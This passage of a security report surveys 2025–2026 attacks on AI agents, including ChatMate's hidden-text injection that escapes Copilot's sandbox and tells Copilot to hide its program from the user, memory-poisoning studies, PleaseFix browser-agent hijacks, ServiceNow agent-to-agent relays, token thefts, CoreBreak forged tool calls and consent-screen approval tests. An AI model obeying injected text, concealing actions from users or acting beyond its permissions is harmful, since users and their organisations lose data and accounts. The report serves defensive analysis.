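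OpenAI removed the prompt setting from the web address four days after Zenity reported it. This prevented attackers from forging new agents with a link, but would not by itself have stopped an agent already running on a schedule. Zenity also blamed the Builder for changing approval settings in response to written instructions, and it mentions no fix for this.

### ChatMate: a live channel into Copilot

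With AgentForger, the attacker had to wait for the next scheduled run. An attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot allowed a more conversational exchange, though only within one chat session. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026), from Rubrik Zero Labs, part of the data security company Rubrik, describes how the researcher Ori Lahav built the attack.

Copilot writes and runs small Python programs for jobs such as analysing a spreadsheet. Microsoft runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, to limit the damage a harmful program can do. ChatMate began with a Word document that looked like a routine business letter but had instructions to Copilot hidden behind a white rectangle. When the user uploaded the letter and asked Copilot to fill in the details, Copilot read the hidden text and ran the attacker's program. Copilot normally refuses to run code that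 seems to inspect the sandbox, so Lahav disguised his as a performance test. In rare cases Copilot examined the code first and declined to run it.

The next steps relied on ordinary software flaws. Any program in the sandbox could edit a startup script that ran with full administrator rights, and Lahav used this to gain those rights. He then found a background service that accepted requests from the sandbox without checking who sent them. The service wrote files on the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs, and Lahav used it to run his own code there. The host had internet access and shared a folder with the sandbox, which together gave him a route from the isolated program to an outside server.

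At first he used the route only to copy out documents that users had uploaded to Copilot. This yielded little, because most of the mail, files and chats that Copilot can search never enter the sandbox. He then realised that data could also travel inwards. The hidden text in the letter told Copilot to treat the program's output as instructions and to send the results back to the program.

The letter also contained an instruction not to mention the program to the user. An attacker could now type a request on his own computer, and it would reach Copilot as program output. Copilot would carry it out with the victim's permissions and return the answer, which the attacker could read before choosing the next request. In EchoLeak, the attacker could take only what Copilot had fetched for the employee's question.

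ChatMate worked only if somebody uploaded the document, and its channel closed when the chat reached its maximum number of turns. Lahav checked and found that he could not reach other customers' data from the host. Microsoft had repaired the flaws before he recorded his demonstration, so the recording simulates the internet link to the attacker. He reports that he had earlier sent documents over the host's real connection.

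Rubrik calls this kind of control "remote prompt execution" and presents ChatMate as its first documented case. But it acknowledges that Reprompt, an earlier attack on Copilot by the security firm Varonis, used a closely related loop. In Reprompt, a server sent follow-up instructions based on Copilot's previous answers. Reprompt used Copilot's normal internet access, whereas ChatMate had to create a connection from a place designed to have none.

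### False memories

Many agents store facts about their users between conversations so that the sales representative, for example, does not have to repeat how she likes her quotations formatted. Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store something that serves an attacker. A false memory can affect sessions that begin long after the attack, whereas a chat session ends and an agent on a schedule can be deleted.

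*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice, even though the email is no longer in its context.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could plant false memories in an assistant by controlling only a document. The attacker could not see the assistant's memory and took no part in later conversations. The researchers created 700 pairs, each matching a document with a false memory an attacker might want to plant. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including legal filings, news articles and code. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs,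 or the assistant's manner in conversation. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as where to upload exported files.

Two language models developed a reusable attack text. One proposed the text, the other criticised the attempts that failed, and the first revised its proposal. The finished text could carry any false memory and fit into any document.

For the attack to succeed, the assistant had to store the false memory, retrieve it in a later session and then act on it. To test the last two steps, the researchers started new sessions for 400 of the goals, without the original document. They tested half in short conversations and half in a simulated work environment built with OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant.

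First-stage results varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories about actions, or 7.5%. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory of this type, it did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model.

The last range is not the success rate of the whole attack, because the researchers tested storage separately from the later stages. They did this to get enough cases for the later tests even from models that rarely stored false memories. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 7.5% chance of storage and even an 89% chance of action would give an overall success rate below 7%, assuming the assistant always retrieves the memory.

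Pulipaka and colleagues also report combined rates for assistants that use a separate program to manage their memories. The attacker's intended behaviour appeared in 41.0–73.9% of the conversation tests. For actions, the rate reached 66% when the new task was close to the attacker's goal. A separate memory manager can also make defence harder, because it may process a conversation after it has ended, when a check on the live conversation can no longer help.

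Once a false memory is stored, its effects depend partly on the memory system. Yang and colleagues built 155 series of office, travel, banking and chat tasks, placed an attacker's text in a single tool result and followed its effects through later tasks. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. In some cases, the agent kept retrieving the original entry. In others, it acted on the false memory and then saved a record of what it had done, creating a second poisoned entry. An administrator who deletes only the first entry may therefore leave the attack in place.

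*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and finds Hermes considerably easier to poison. Hermes stores information more freely and loads its memory into its basic instructions at the start of every session. These behaviors also help it with long tasks.

Some evidence suggests that an agent already in use may be harder to poison than a new one. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that existing memories that were relevant and correct cut the rate of successful injection in GPT-4o-mini to 25%. In another test, an agent that retrieved only three memories stored almost all the false entries but hardly ever acted on them. Retrieving ten made the attack more successful. These experiments used older and smaller models than Pulipaka and colleagues did, so the results may not hold for current products.

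Users can also turn off memory when they do not need it. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* recommends this as a defense against ZombieAgent, a set of ChatGPT flaws reported by the security firm Radware.

### PleaseFix: agents in a logged-in browser

An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. If the sales representative is logged in to her mail, the agent works in the same session and can use her mail without an OAuth grant, so OAuth scopes do not limit it. The agent can do whatever she could do on the page unless the browser's maker blocks the action.

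A browser's same-origin policy normally prevents a page on one website from reading pages on another. An agent that works across several tabs undoes much of this separation. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, text on an untrusted page can make the agent act on any other site where the user is logged in. The result resembles cross-site request forgery, except that the agent can carry out a series of steps and read the responses.

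Zenity calls attacks of this kind PleaseFix. Zenity (2026) announced the first of them in March, against Perplexity's Comet browser. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. When the victim asked Comet to accept it, the agent read files on her computer and sent their contents to the attacker's website. According to Zenity Labs, Comet raised internal warnings during the attack, but it had already sent the data. Perplexity blocked the agent's access to local files before publication, but the researchers later found two ways around the block.

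By August, Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* covered five products: Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge. Several of the attacks gave the attacker access that would outlast the agent's task. In one, the victim asked Claude in Chrome to summarise her latest email, and invisible instructions in a message took over the task. The attack shared every file in her Google Drive with the attacker's account. It also took over her Slack and X accounts by requesting a new login or password and passing on the verification codes that arrived in her Gmail. After removing Claude from her browser, an administrator would still have had to undo the file sharing and recover the accounts separately. Zenity reports that the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting.

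An attacker could also add false entries to the browser's history, which the agent later took as facts about the user. This required only one click on a link, by the user or the agent, and the entries stayed until somebody cleared the history. Zenity used such entries to get Atlas to add the attacker to a private GitHub repository, which gave the attacker continuing access to the source code. Zenity also used them to get Gemini to delete running servers from the victim's Amazon cloud account.

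In one attack on Atlas, a user asked the agent to sign her up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment under the post directed the agent to a malicious page. Atlas then opened WhatsApp in her browser and sent phishing messages to all her contacts. SecurityWeek reported in August that the attacks on Atlas and Claude in Chrome remained unpatched.

### From one agent to another

Text from one user can also pass through several agents before it does harm. ServiceNow sells companies software for managing support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can hand work to one another. If an agent cannot complete a request, a coordinating program looks for another agent on the same team that can. In November 2025, The Hacker News covered research on this feature and reported that ServiceNow put agents in a shared team and made them available to each other by default.

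The research came from AppOmni, which sells monitoring for such agents. Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research, created a user who could open tickets but could not read other people's. Acting as this user, he opened a ticket and wrote a request in its description for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find other agents if it could not do so alone. An administrator then ran an agent that read and summarised tickets. That agent passed the request to a second one, which could edit records. The second agent copied the confidential text into the user's ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

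The second agent had more tools than the first but the same access rights. Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts the task, so both had the permissions of the administrator who started this one. ServiceNow's access rules had correctly kept an ordinary user out of the confidential ticket, but the agents became confused deputies, using the administrator's permissions on that user's behalf.

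In other tests, Costello used longer instructions to make an agent give a malicious user the administrator role. That user would then have kept full access without further help from an agent. These attacks worked only when the agents' tools could run without supervision. ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and it clarified its documentation.

Agents from different companies can pass on requests in the same way. In Zenity's second attack on Atlas, the browser agent filled the victim's Amazon basket and entered the attacker's delivery address. Atlas could not press the final purchase button, so it asked Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. The restriction applied only to Atlas, and Rufus received the request through the victim's logged-in session.

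### What attackers have done so far

Researchers carried out all the attacks described above. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no detected abuse of AgentForger. According to PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, the PleaseFix research did not confirm widespread exploitation. Rubrik describes only its own tests of ChatMate. The lack of reports is fairly weak evidence that attackers haven't used these methods, because a hijacked agent's actions can look normal in a company's logs.

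The clearest reports of real attacks concern skills. Zenity says it found an active campaign to steal credentials through agent skills, which fits with the hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills that Acronis, another security vendor, identified. Pulipaka and colleagues cite industry reports on memory poisoning, including one from Microsoft's Defender security team, that cover malicious web pages and lasting recommendations planted in an assistant's memory. A planted recommendation may only steer a user towards a product, but an instruction to forward her invoices could enter memory the same way.

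## Attacks that bypass the model

In all the attacks described so far, a model followed an attacker's text. An attacker can also use an agent's permissions without manipulating a model, by stealing the agent's tokens, sending a forged tool call to the software that runs its tools, or gaining access to the platform where people configure and control agents. Safety training and filters against injected instructions work on a model's input and output, so they do not help against these attacks.

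### Salesloft Drift: tokens for hundreds of companies

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many companies connected it to their Salesforce records through OAuth. Salesloft stored the resulting tokens in its own AWS account, so anyone who got into that account could collect tokens for many companies at once. The security of these companies' Salesforce data therefore also depended on Salesloft's AWS account, though SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved Salesforce application.

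The attacker first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company stored its source code. According to a Salesloft statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker had access between March and June 2025, downloaded material, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft did not explain how the attacker got into the GitHub account or moved from there to AWS. According to SpecterOps, the attacker reached AWS with credentials that Salesloft had stored in GitHub.

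*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), by Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google's Threat Intelligence Group and its incident response firm Mandiant, describes what the attacker did with the tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, the attacker exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, including customer accounts, user details, sales opportunities and support cases. The attacker used valid tokens from an application that Salesforce's customers had approved, and did not exploit any flaw in Salesforce. The attacker also did not have to write anything to the chat agent, so the same theft would have worked against a connected program with no AI in it.

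The attacker then searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to other systems, such as AWS and the data platform Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues believe the campaign's main purpose was to collect these credentials. Support cases can contain such keys because customers sometimes paste them in while describing a problem. Cloudflare, a web security and delivery company, searched its own stolen cases and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025). It saw no suspicious use of the tokens but replaced them all.

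Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the attacker did not necessarily take data from all of them. Several companies confirmed losses. The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident* reports that Cloudflare and the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks each published an account of how the campaign had affected them.

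On 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its application marketplace. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, a separate connection, and had used them on 9 August to access mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and switched off the connection. Larsen and colleagues then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the product as stolen. Each system issues its own tokens, so revoking an agent's Salesforce token does not end the agent's access to company mail.

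Revocation also came too late to protect any passwords and keys in the exported data, so each victim had to find these in its own records and replace them. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August and informed its customers on 2 September, according to Techzine's *Cloudflare confirms impact of Salesloft Drift data breach on customers*.

### Context.ai: one employee's token

A similar theft in 2026 began at Context.ai, a small company that makes AI agents. Its AI Office Suite, released in June 2025 for individual users, included agents that could act in a user's other applications. The security vendor Trend Micro traces the intrusion to Lumma Stealer, malware that steals credentials, which infected Context.ai in about February 2026.

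According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company found an intruder in its AWS environment in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, and shut down both the environment and the product. In April, after receiving information from the cloud hosting company Vercel, it learned that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the servers could not by itself cancel tokens the intruder had already copied.

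One of these tokens gave access to a Vercel employee's work account. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but the employee had signed up with that account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account and moved on to internal systems. There the attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs, often including passwords and keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read its value afterwards, but the variables the attacker obtained did not have this protection. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a small number of additional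 accounts. Neither company's statement explains how the attacker got from a token to control of the whole Google account.

The stolen Drift tokens gave the attacker direct access to the records of hundreds of companies. At Vercel, one employee's stolen token was enough to reach the company's internal systems and, through them, its customers' secrets. The employee had connected Context.ai's agent, which Vercel had not bought, so Context.ai would not have been on a list of the company's AI suppliers.

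### CoreBreak: forged tool calls

To use a tool, a model returns a structured message with the tool's name and the values to use, and ordinary software then runs the tool. When the sales agent answers an enquiry, for example, its model returns a message that names the mail tool and contains the customer's address and the text of the reply. The software should run the tool only if the message came from the model. In products from AWS, Google and Vercel, some parts of the software accepted any data that looked like a tool call or an approval.

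The researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented these flaws at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 and called the pattern CoreBreak. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model never ran in several of the attacks, so even strict instructions from the developer to the model had no effect. The three companies' products had different flaws, and an attacker needed different access for each.

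**AWS.** Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents. A customer's program sends it a conversation, which the service normally passes to a model. If the last message contained a tool call, however, the service could run the tool without passing the conversation to the model first. An attacker who was supposed only to ask the agent questions could therefore choose the tool and its inputs. The attacker needed a login with permission to send such requests, and AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) notes that the attack worked only with tools the customer had set up for that agent. The flaw had a CVSS severity score of 8.6 out of 10. AWS fixed the service by 31 July, but a similar shortcut remains in the open-source code on which, according to the researchers, the service is built.

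**Google.** Developers who build agents with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) can require a person to approve a sensitive tool call before it runs. An attacker who could insert events into a session's history could forge that approval, bypassing both the human reviewer and the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), a record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists three missing checks. ADK did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed confirmation, or that the approved values matched those in the original call. The flaw scored 9.3, but the record gives no example of how an outsider would get write access to a session's history. That access depends on how the developer built the application.

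Ingber and Ivgi found a second flaw in an optional ADK feature for resuming interrupted work. ADK accepted tool calls inside user messages and could run them directly. Google fixed both flaws in version 2.5.0, released in July, but that version had another flaw, which Google disclosed in September. According to Lutra Security's *Remote Code Execution in Google ADK for Python* (2026), an attacker could run any code by submitting a manipulated recording of a test session through ADK's web interface. The attacker didn't need to log in, but pytest, a common testing program, had to be installed. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and customers had to upgrade again, to version 2.7.0.

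**Vercel.** Two of Vercel's software packages let the coding agents Codex and OpenCode work in a sandbox while some of their tools run outside it, on the host computer. A relay passes tool calls from the sandbox to the host. It accepted calls from any program whose command line included the location of an approved helper script, which a malicious program could easily add. The attacker had to get such a program running in the sandbox, for example by hiding it in a software package that the agent installed. The attack also required Linux and an active session with at least one host tool. Depending on the tools, the program could look up secrets, publish software or send commands to a cloud service. These flaws scored 6.3, the lowest of the group, which is consistent with the attack requiring more conditions than the others.

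Vercel's repair addresses the missing proof most directly. When the model makes a tool call, the software creates a short-lived, single-use authorisation for that tool and the values passed to it, and the relay accepts only a request that matches. A month earlier, Vercel had repaired a related weakness that let a client program forge approvals, and it credited Anthropic's model Claude and Anthropic's security team with helping.

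The Hacker News found nothing in the vendors' advisories about whether anyone had exploited the CoreBreak flaws before they were fixed. Ingber and Ivgi sent the vendors working attack code but have not published it.

### OpenClaw: a web page that could log in

An attacker who can log in to the program that controls an agent can give the agent orders. For OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, that program is called the gateway. It runs on the user's computer and manages conversations with the agent, connections to messaging services and other linked devices. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, and its designers trusted those connections. But web pages also run code on that computer, in the user's browser.

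In February 2026, Oasis Security, which sells access controls for AI agents, published an attack based on this assumption. Its *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes a developer who protects the gateway with a password and visits a malicious website. A script on the page opens a continuous connection called a WebSocket to the gateway. Browsers' same-origin policy does not block such connections, leaving the server to decide whether to accept one from an outside page.

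*Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) identifies three weaknesses that together made the attack possible. First, the gateway checked which website a connection came from only if the connecting program identified itself as the web dashboard or a chat window, so the script could skip the check by identifying itself as OpenClaw's command-line tool. Second, the gateway limited password guesses to ten a minute for outside connections but not for connections from the same computer. Third, it approved new devices on the same computer without asking the user.

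In Oasis's laboratory, the script made more than 300 guesses a second. At that rate, it would get through a list of 10,000 passwords in about 30 seconds and a list of 100,000 in roughly five minutes. At ten guesses a minute, the longer list would take about a week. The gateway did not record the failed attempts.

Oasis's technical paper shows that a website could take full control of a developer's agent only in some setups, although Oasis claims that any website could. The password had to be on the attacker's list, and the page had to stay open until the script tried that password. OpenClaw also offers a long random token instead of a password, and a script making 300 attempts a second could not guess one. In early 2026 the connection worked in Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox, but Safari blocked it.

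Once logged in, the attacker could send the agent messages, read its past conversations and schedule new jobs. The model did run at this stage, but it received the attacker's requests as messages from its owner, not as outside text that it might distrust. The attacker could also send commands directly to linked devices. Each device had a policy on which commands it accepted, but the gateway could change those policies. Oasis describes the result as equivalent to taking over the whole computer. In its demonstration, a script on an unrelated website guessed the password and exchanged messages with the agent. OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours of the report.

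### Dialogflow CX: one editor and many agents

The attacker in Google's case already had an account. Dialogflow CX is a Google Cloud platform that companies use to build chatbots and voice assistants. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) lists customer support, financial services and health care as common uses. Developers can add short Python programs, called Code Blocks, to an agent's workflow, for instance to check a number a customer has typed.

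In July 2026 Varonis, a data security company that sells protection for such systems, described a flaw in how Google ran agents that used Code Blocks. All such agents in a project shared one Google-managed environment. According to Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), a Code Block could overwrite the file that ran the other agents' Code Blocks. The attacker needed only permission to edit workflows, which an administrator could limit to a single agent. Someone allowed to edit only a company's opening-hours bot could therefore have taken over its payments bot, if both used Code Blocks in the same project.

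The replaced file ran each time a user wrote to one of the affected agents. It gave the attacker the full conversation and a way to send replies that seemed to come from the agent. Varonis used this to show users a fake request to log in again, and any password they typed in their next message would have gone to the attacker. The shared environment had unrestricted internet access, so an attacker could send data out even if the company had set up Google's exfiltration protections around its project. Varonis also obtained credentials for one of Google's own service accounts, but that account had few permissions.

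After the attack, the intruder could restore the original Code Block, so an administrator checking the agent's settings would see nothing wrong. The malicious file stayed in Google's environment, which customers could not inspect, and Google's logs did not record the file's replacement. The logs could show edits to the workflow, so Varonis recommends checking them for unusual ones. Varonis knows of no attacks before Google completed its repair in June 2026, but an attack would have left little evidence.

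Google had already fixed another access flaw in the same product in March. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764* (2026) describes a missing permission check on workflow imports, with a severity score of 9.4. A logged-in user with certain roles could exploit the flaw to gain further privileges and possibly take over the whole cloud project.

### What each attacker needed and gained

| Attack | Needed beforehand | Gained |
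|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Access to Salesloft's GitHub and AWS accounts | Salesforce data from many companies, some mail, and credentials pasted into support cases |
| Context.ai | Access to Context.ai's AWS environment | A Vercel employee's accounts, then some Vercel customers' secrets |
| CoreBreak: AWS | A login with permission to call the agent | Direct use of the agent's tools |
| CoreBreak: Google | A way to write in the session history | A forged approval for a sensitive tool |
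| CoreBreak: Vercel | A program already running in the sandbox | Use of tools on the host |
| OpenClaw | A visit to a malicious page and a guessable password | Full control of the agent and access to linked devices |
| Dialogflow CX | Permission to edit one agent | Conversations and replies of other agents in the project |

The OpenClaw attack was the only one a stranger could start with just a website of his own. Both token thieves had to break into a supplier first, but their victims then had no flaw in their own software to repair. The AWS and Dialogflow attackers needed permissions that a company might give to many employees or programs without much thought. These two flaws are more dangerous when an attacker has already stolen an ordinary employee's login.

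AWS is right that its flaw gave an attacker only the tools a customer had set up, and a stolen token's scope likewise limits what an attacker can do with it. But these limits apply only to the first system the attacker enters. If the records there contain a password for another system, the attacker can log in to it with that account's permissions.

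## How permissions determine the size of the loss

An attacker who hijacks an agent can read or change whatever the agent's credentials allow. Security writers often call the resulting damage the blast radius. If a hostile email takes over an agent that can open only a published price list, the attacker learns nothing secret. The same email could expose payroll and bank details if the agent works in the finance director's account. In TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, an executive at the email security company Mimecast likewise says that giving one agent to two employees creates two different risks.

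*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) treats the consequences of prompt injection as dependent on what an agent is authorised to do, and not only on how well its model resists manipulation. For example, an agent with no way to communicate externally cannot send documents out, whatever text it reads.

Many companies give agents access to sensitive systems. IRONSCALES, which sells email security, surveyed 501 IT and security professionals at US organisations with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. Agents could reach email or messaging at 49% of the organisations, internal file stores at 49%, and finance, billing or payment systems at 30%. The survey did not measure how much agents could open within each system.

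### The sales agent's reach

The sales representative in the invented example can open 40,000 files, mostly because colleagues shared whole folders with her. Her agent works through her account, so it can reach all of them, about 133 times the 300 or so it needs to answer enquiries. It can also reach all 25,000 messages in her mailbox, about 28 times the 900 it needs.

Suppose the administrator now puts the 300 files in a folder with 200 related ones and gives the agent access only to that folder. New enquiries go to a separate sales mailbox, which holds 1,200 messages. The agent can then reach 1.7 times the files and 1.3 times the messages it needs. A scope for reading files often covers every file the user can open, so the administrator may have to give the agent its own account to limit it to one folder.

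The administrator could also remove the agent's right to send mail outside the company. This doesn't change what the agent can read, but it removes the most direct way to get data out.

| Setup | Files within reach | Messages within reach | Items the agent could email to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative's full access | 40,000 (133 times the need) | 25,000 (28 times) | 65,000 |
| Full access, no outside mail | 40,000 (133 times) | 25,000 (28 times) | 0 |
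| Narrowed access | 500 (1.7 times) | 1,200 (1.3 times) | 1,700 |
| Narrowed access, no outside mail | 500 (1.7 times) | 1,200 (1.3 times) | 0 |

Narrowing the agent's access cuts the total by about 97%, from 65,000 items to 1,700, and the agent can still do its whole job. If it cannot send outside mail, it can only draft replies to customers for the representative to send. The zeros in the table apply only to email. An attacker might still get data out through an image or a link, or use the agent to send a fake login page to the representative's colleagues.

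The counts don't measure how sensitive each item is. A competitor would probably prefer one file of negotiated customer prices to thousands of old brochures. If that file is among the 300 the agent needs, limiting the agent to those 300 would still allow much of the possible damage. A file containing a password can extend the loss to another system, as in the Salesloft Drift thefts. The counts also cover only what the agent can read, not the records a hijacked agent could alter or delete.

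### Own account, shared account or application-wide grant

If the agent uses the representative's own account, the loss cannot exceed what she could open or change herself. The loss can be larger if ten representatives share an agent whose account can open everything that any of them can. Suppose all ten can open the same 30,000 files, and each can open another 10,000 that the others cannot. The shared account then reaches 130,000 files, about 433 times as many as the task needs, and a hostile email to any of the ten could put all of them at risk.

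A shared account can also be safer than a personal one. If the administrator creates a service account that can open only the 500-file folder, a hijacked agent can reach far less than it could through the representative's account. A shared account becomes dangerous when the administrator gives it enough access for everybody's work.

An incident is harder to handle when employees share an agent's account. The account's records may not show which employee started a run, and shutting the account down stops the agent for everyone. Gravitee, which sells a platform for managing agents, reported on a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK in *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (November 2026). Only 17% said their organisations gave each agent its own identity, and only 6% could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour.

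An application-wide grant usually has the largest reach. If the wholesaler has 200 employees, each with a mailbox the size of the representative's, an agent permitted to read all mail can reach five million messages. The security vendor Straiker concluded that agents companies build for themselves have the broadest potential impact because they work inside the organisation's trust boundary (SecurityInfoWatch, *Straiker Report Highlights Security Risks Across Enterprise AI Agents*).

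An application can also sign in without an employee, so a thief needs only its secret. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke them* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an attacker's AI agent found an application's secret in public code and used it to sign in. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent was copying data from the company's store of passwords and keys.

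### How harmless permissions combine

An agent that can both read files and send mail can pass a customer list to a stranger, which it couldn't do with only one of those permissions. If one administrator approves the file connector in March and another approves the mail connector in June, each may have made a sensible decision without considering what the two allow together.

The systems that receive the agent's requests do not detect the combination either. Muruaga notes that standard access controls check each request without regard to what the agent did earlier in the session. Checking every pair of permissions by hand soon becomes impractical, since an agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs.

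Dangerous combinations are common in agents already on sale. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on the AI Risk Quadrant, in which independent researchers assessed 100 commercial and publicly available agents. Nearly all had the conditions that would let an attacker take them over with a single hostile document.

Some agents also reach data that nobody meant to give them. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms by the password management company 1Password. At about four in ten organisations, agents reached data they weren't approved to use. Across the survey, agents accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved. 40% of developers gave agents access that stayed active after the task ended.

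### Agents nobody uses

An agent that nobody uses anymore needs no access to files, so any access it still has is unnecessary. In October 2026, Arrakis Security, a start-up that sells security for AI agents, published a study of how common such agents are. Its researchers examined thousands of agents in customers' live systems over 12 weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days, but they still had their credentials and connections.

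The 60-day figure probably overstates how many agents companies have abandoned. An agent that prepares a quarterly report can sit idle for almost three months and still be in use. The 44% that had not run for 180 days is better evidence of neglect, because a quarterly agent would have run in that time, although the figure may include agents for yearly jobs.

A dormant agent becomes a risk when somebody can start it. Many agents have a webhook, a web address that starts them when another program sends a request to it. If the request needs no signature, the agent cannot verify the sender, and in some cases anyone who knows the address can start the agent. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook that worked from outside the organisation. Of all agents, active or dormant, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger of any kind. An agent started by an outsider runs with all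 its stored access, although starting it does not by itself give the outsider its data.

Arrakis also found that 19% of the agents used keys and tokens that never expired and were written into their settings. Seventy percent of the agents connected to at least one type of service that Arrakis classed as sensitive, such as cloud storage. For 99.4% of those agents, Arrakis could not verify any protection against data loss on the connection, though such protection may have existed.

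These percentages may not hold for other companies, because Arrakis studied its own customers, who had chosen to buy a product for finding such problems. They may have had more neglected agents than most companies, or been more careful. Calcalist reports that Arrakis employs around 20 people, which suggests a fairly small customer base. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of customers or the exact number of agents, so a few companies with many abandoned agents could account for much of the result. Arrakis also decided what counted as an exposure, and it profits from alarming results.

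Token Security, a second vendor, similarly found that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it examined had never been used but still had working credentials. Its chief executive discusses the finding in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026). 51% of these chatbots' external actions used fixed credentials written into the settings instead of OAuth tokens. Token Security sells access controls for agents, so the two studies share a commercial bias. Together they make it likely that idle agents with working access are common, but they don't establish the rate at a typical company.

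### Agents that approve new access

A calculation of what an agent can reach can also go out of date while the agent is working. For example, a browser agent can approve a consent screen that gives a third party access to its user's account, and that access remains after the agent has finished.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, October 2026) reports tests of whether text on a web page could cause this. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. The attacker had added a two-sentence note saying the work could not continue until somebody cleared an access review. The note linked to a consent screen where an outside application was requesting access to the user's account. In a second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks listed in a guide. The attacker's text in the guide gave a web address that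 would receive the account's billing events.

The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. Without a defence, they completed the attacker's action in all 73 runs, approving the request on a consent screen in 53 and registering an address in 20. In all 53 approvals, the consent screen showed the word "privileged" in the requested scope. In 92 comparison runs with a harmless note, no agent tried either action. Most of those runs were an easy test, because the page in the first scenario no longer linked to the consent screen. The 20 runs in the second scenario are more informative, because the link to the settings page remained.

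Hossen also instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. On another version of the pages, with wording and labels that made the danger more obvious, the same instruction reduced the attack's success rate to 1 in 10. These rates are imprecise because each comes from only ten runs (the 95% interval for the first is 35% to 93%), but a developer who had tested only the labelled pages would have thought the instruction far more effective than it was.

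The 73 out of 73 result depends on a direct note in the main text of the page. When Hossen put a less direct note in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the access in 4 of 10 runs and the older GPT-5.4 in none. The test server also required no login or second confirmation. Hossen did not test services that require an administrator's consent for sensitive permissions, as Microsoft's often do.

### Permissions for a single task

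Hossen's other defence did not depend on the model. Before the agent started, the server received a list of what the user's task authorised, such as giving a named application access to a named account. For a request to summarise a page, the list was empty. The server compared every approval with the list. The agents still tried to carry out the attack in all 70 runs with this check, and the server refused each time. It allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

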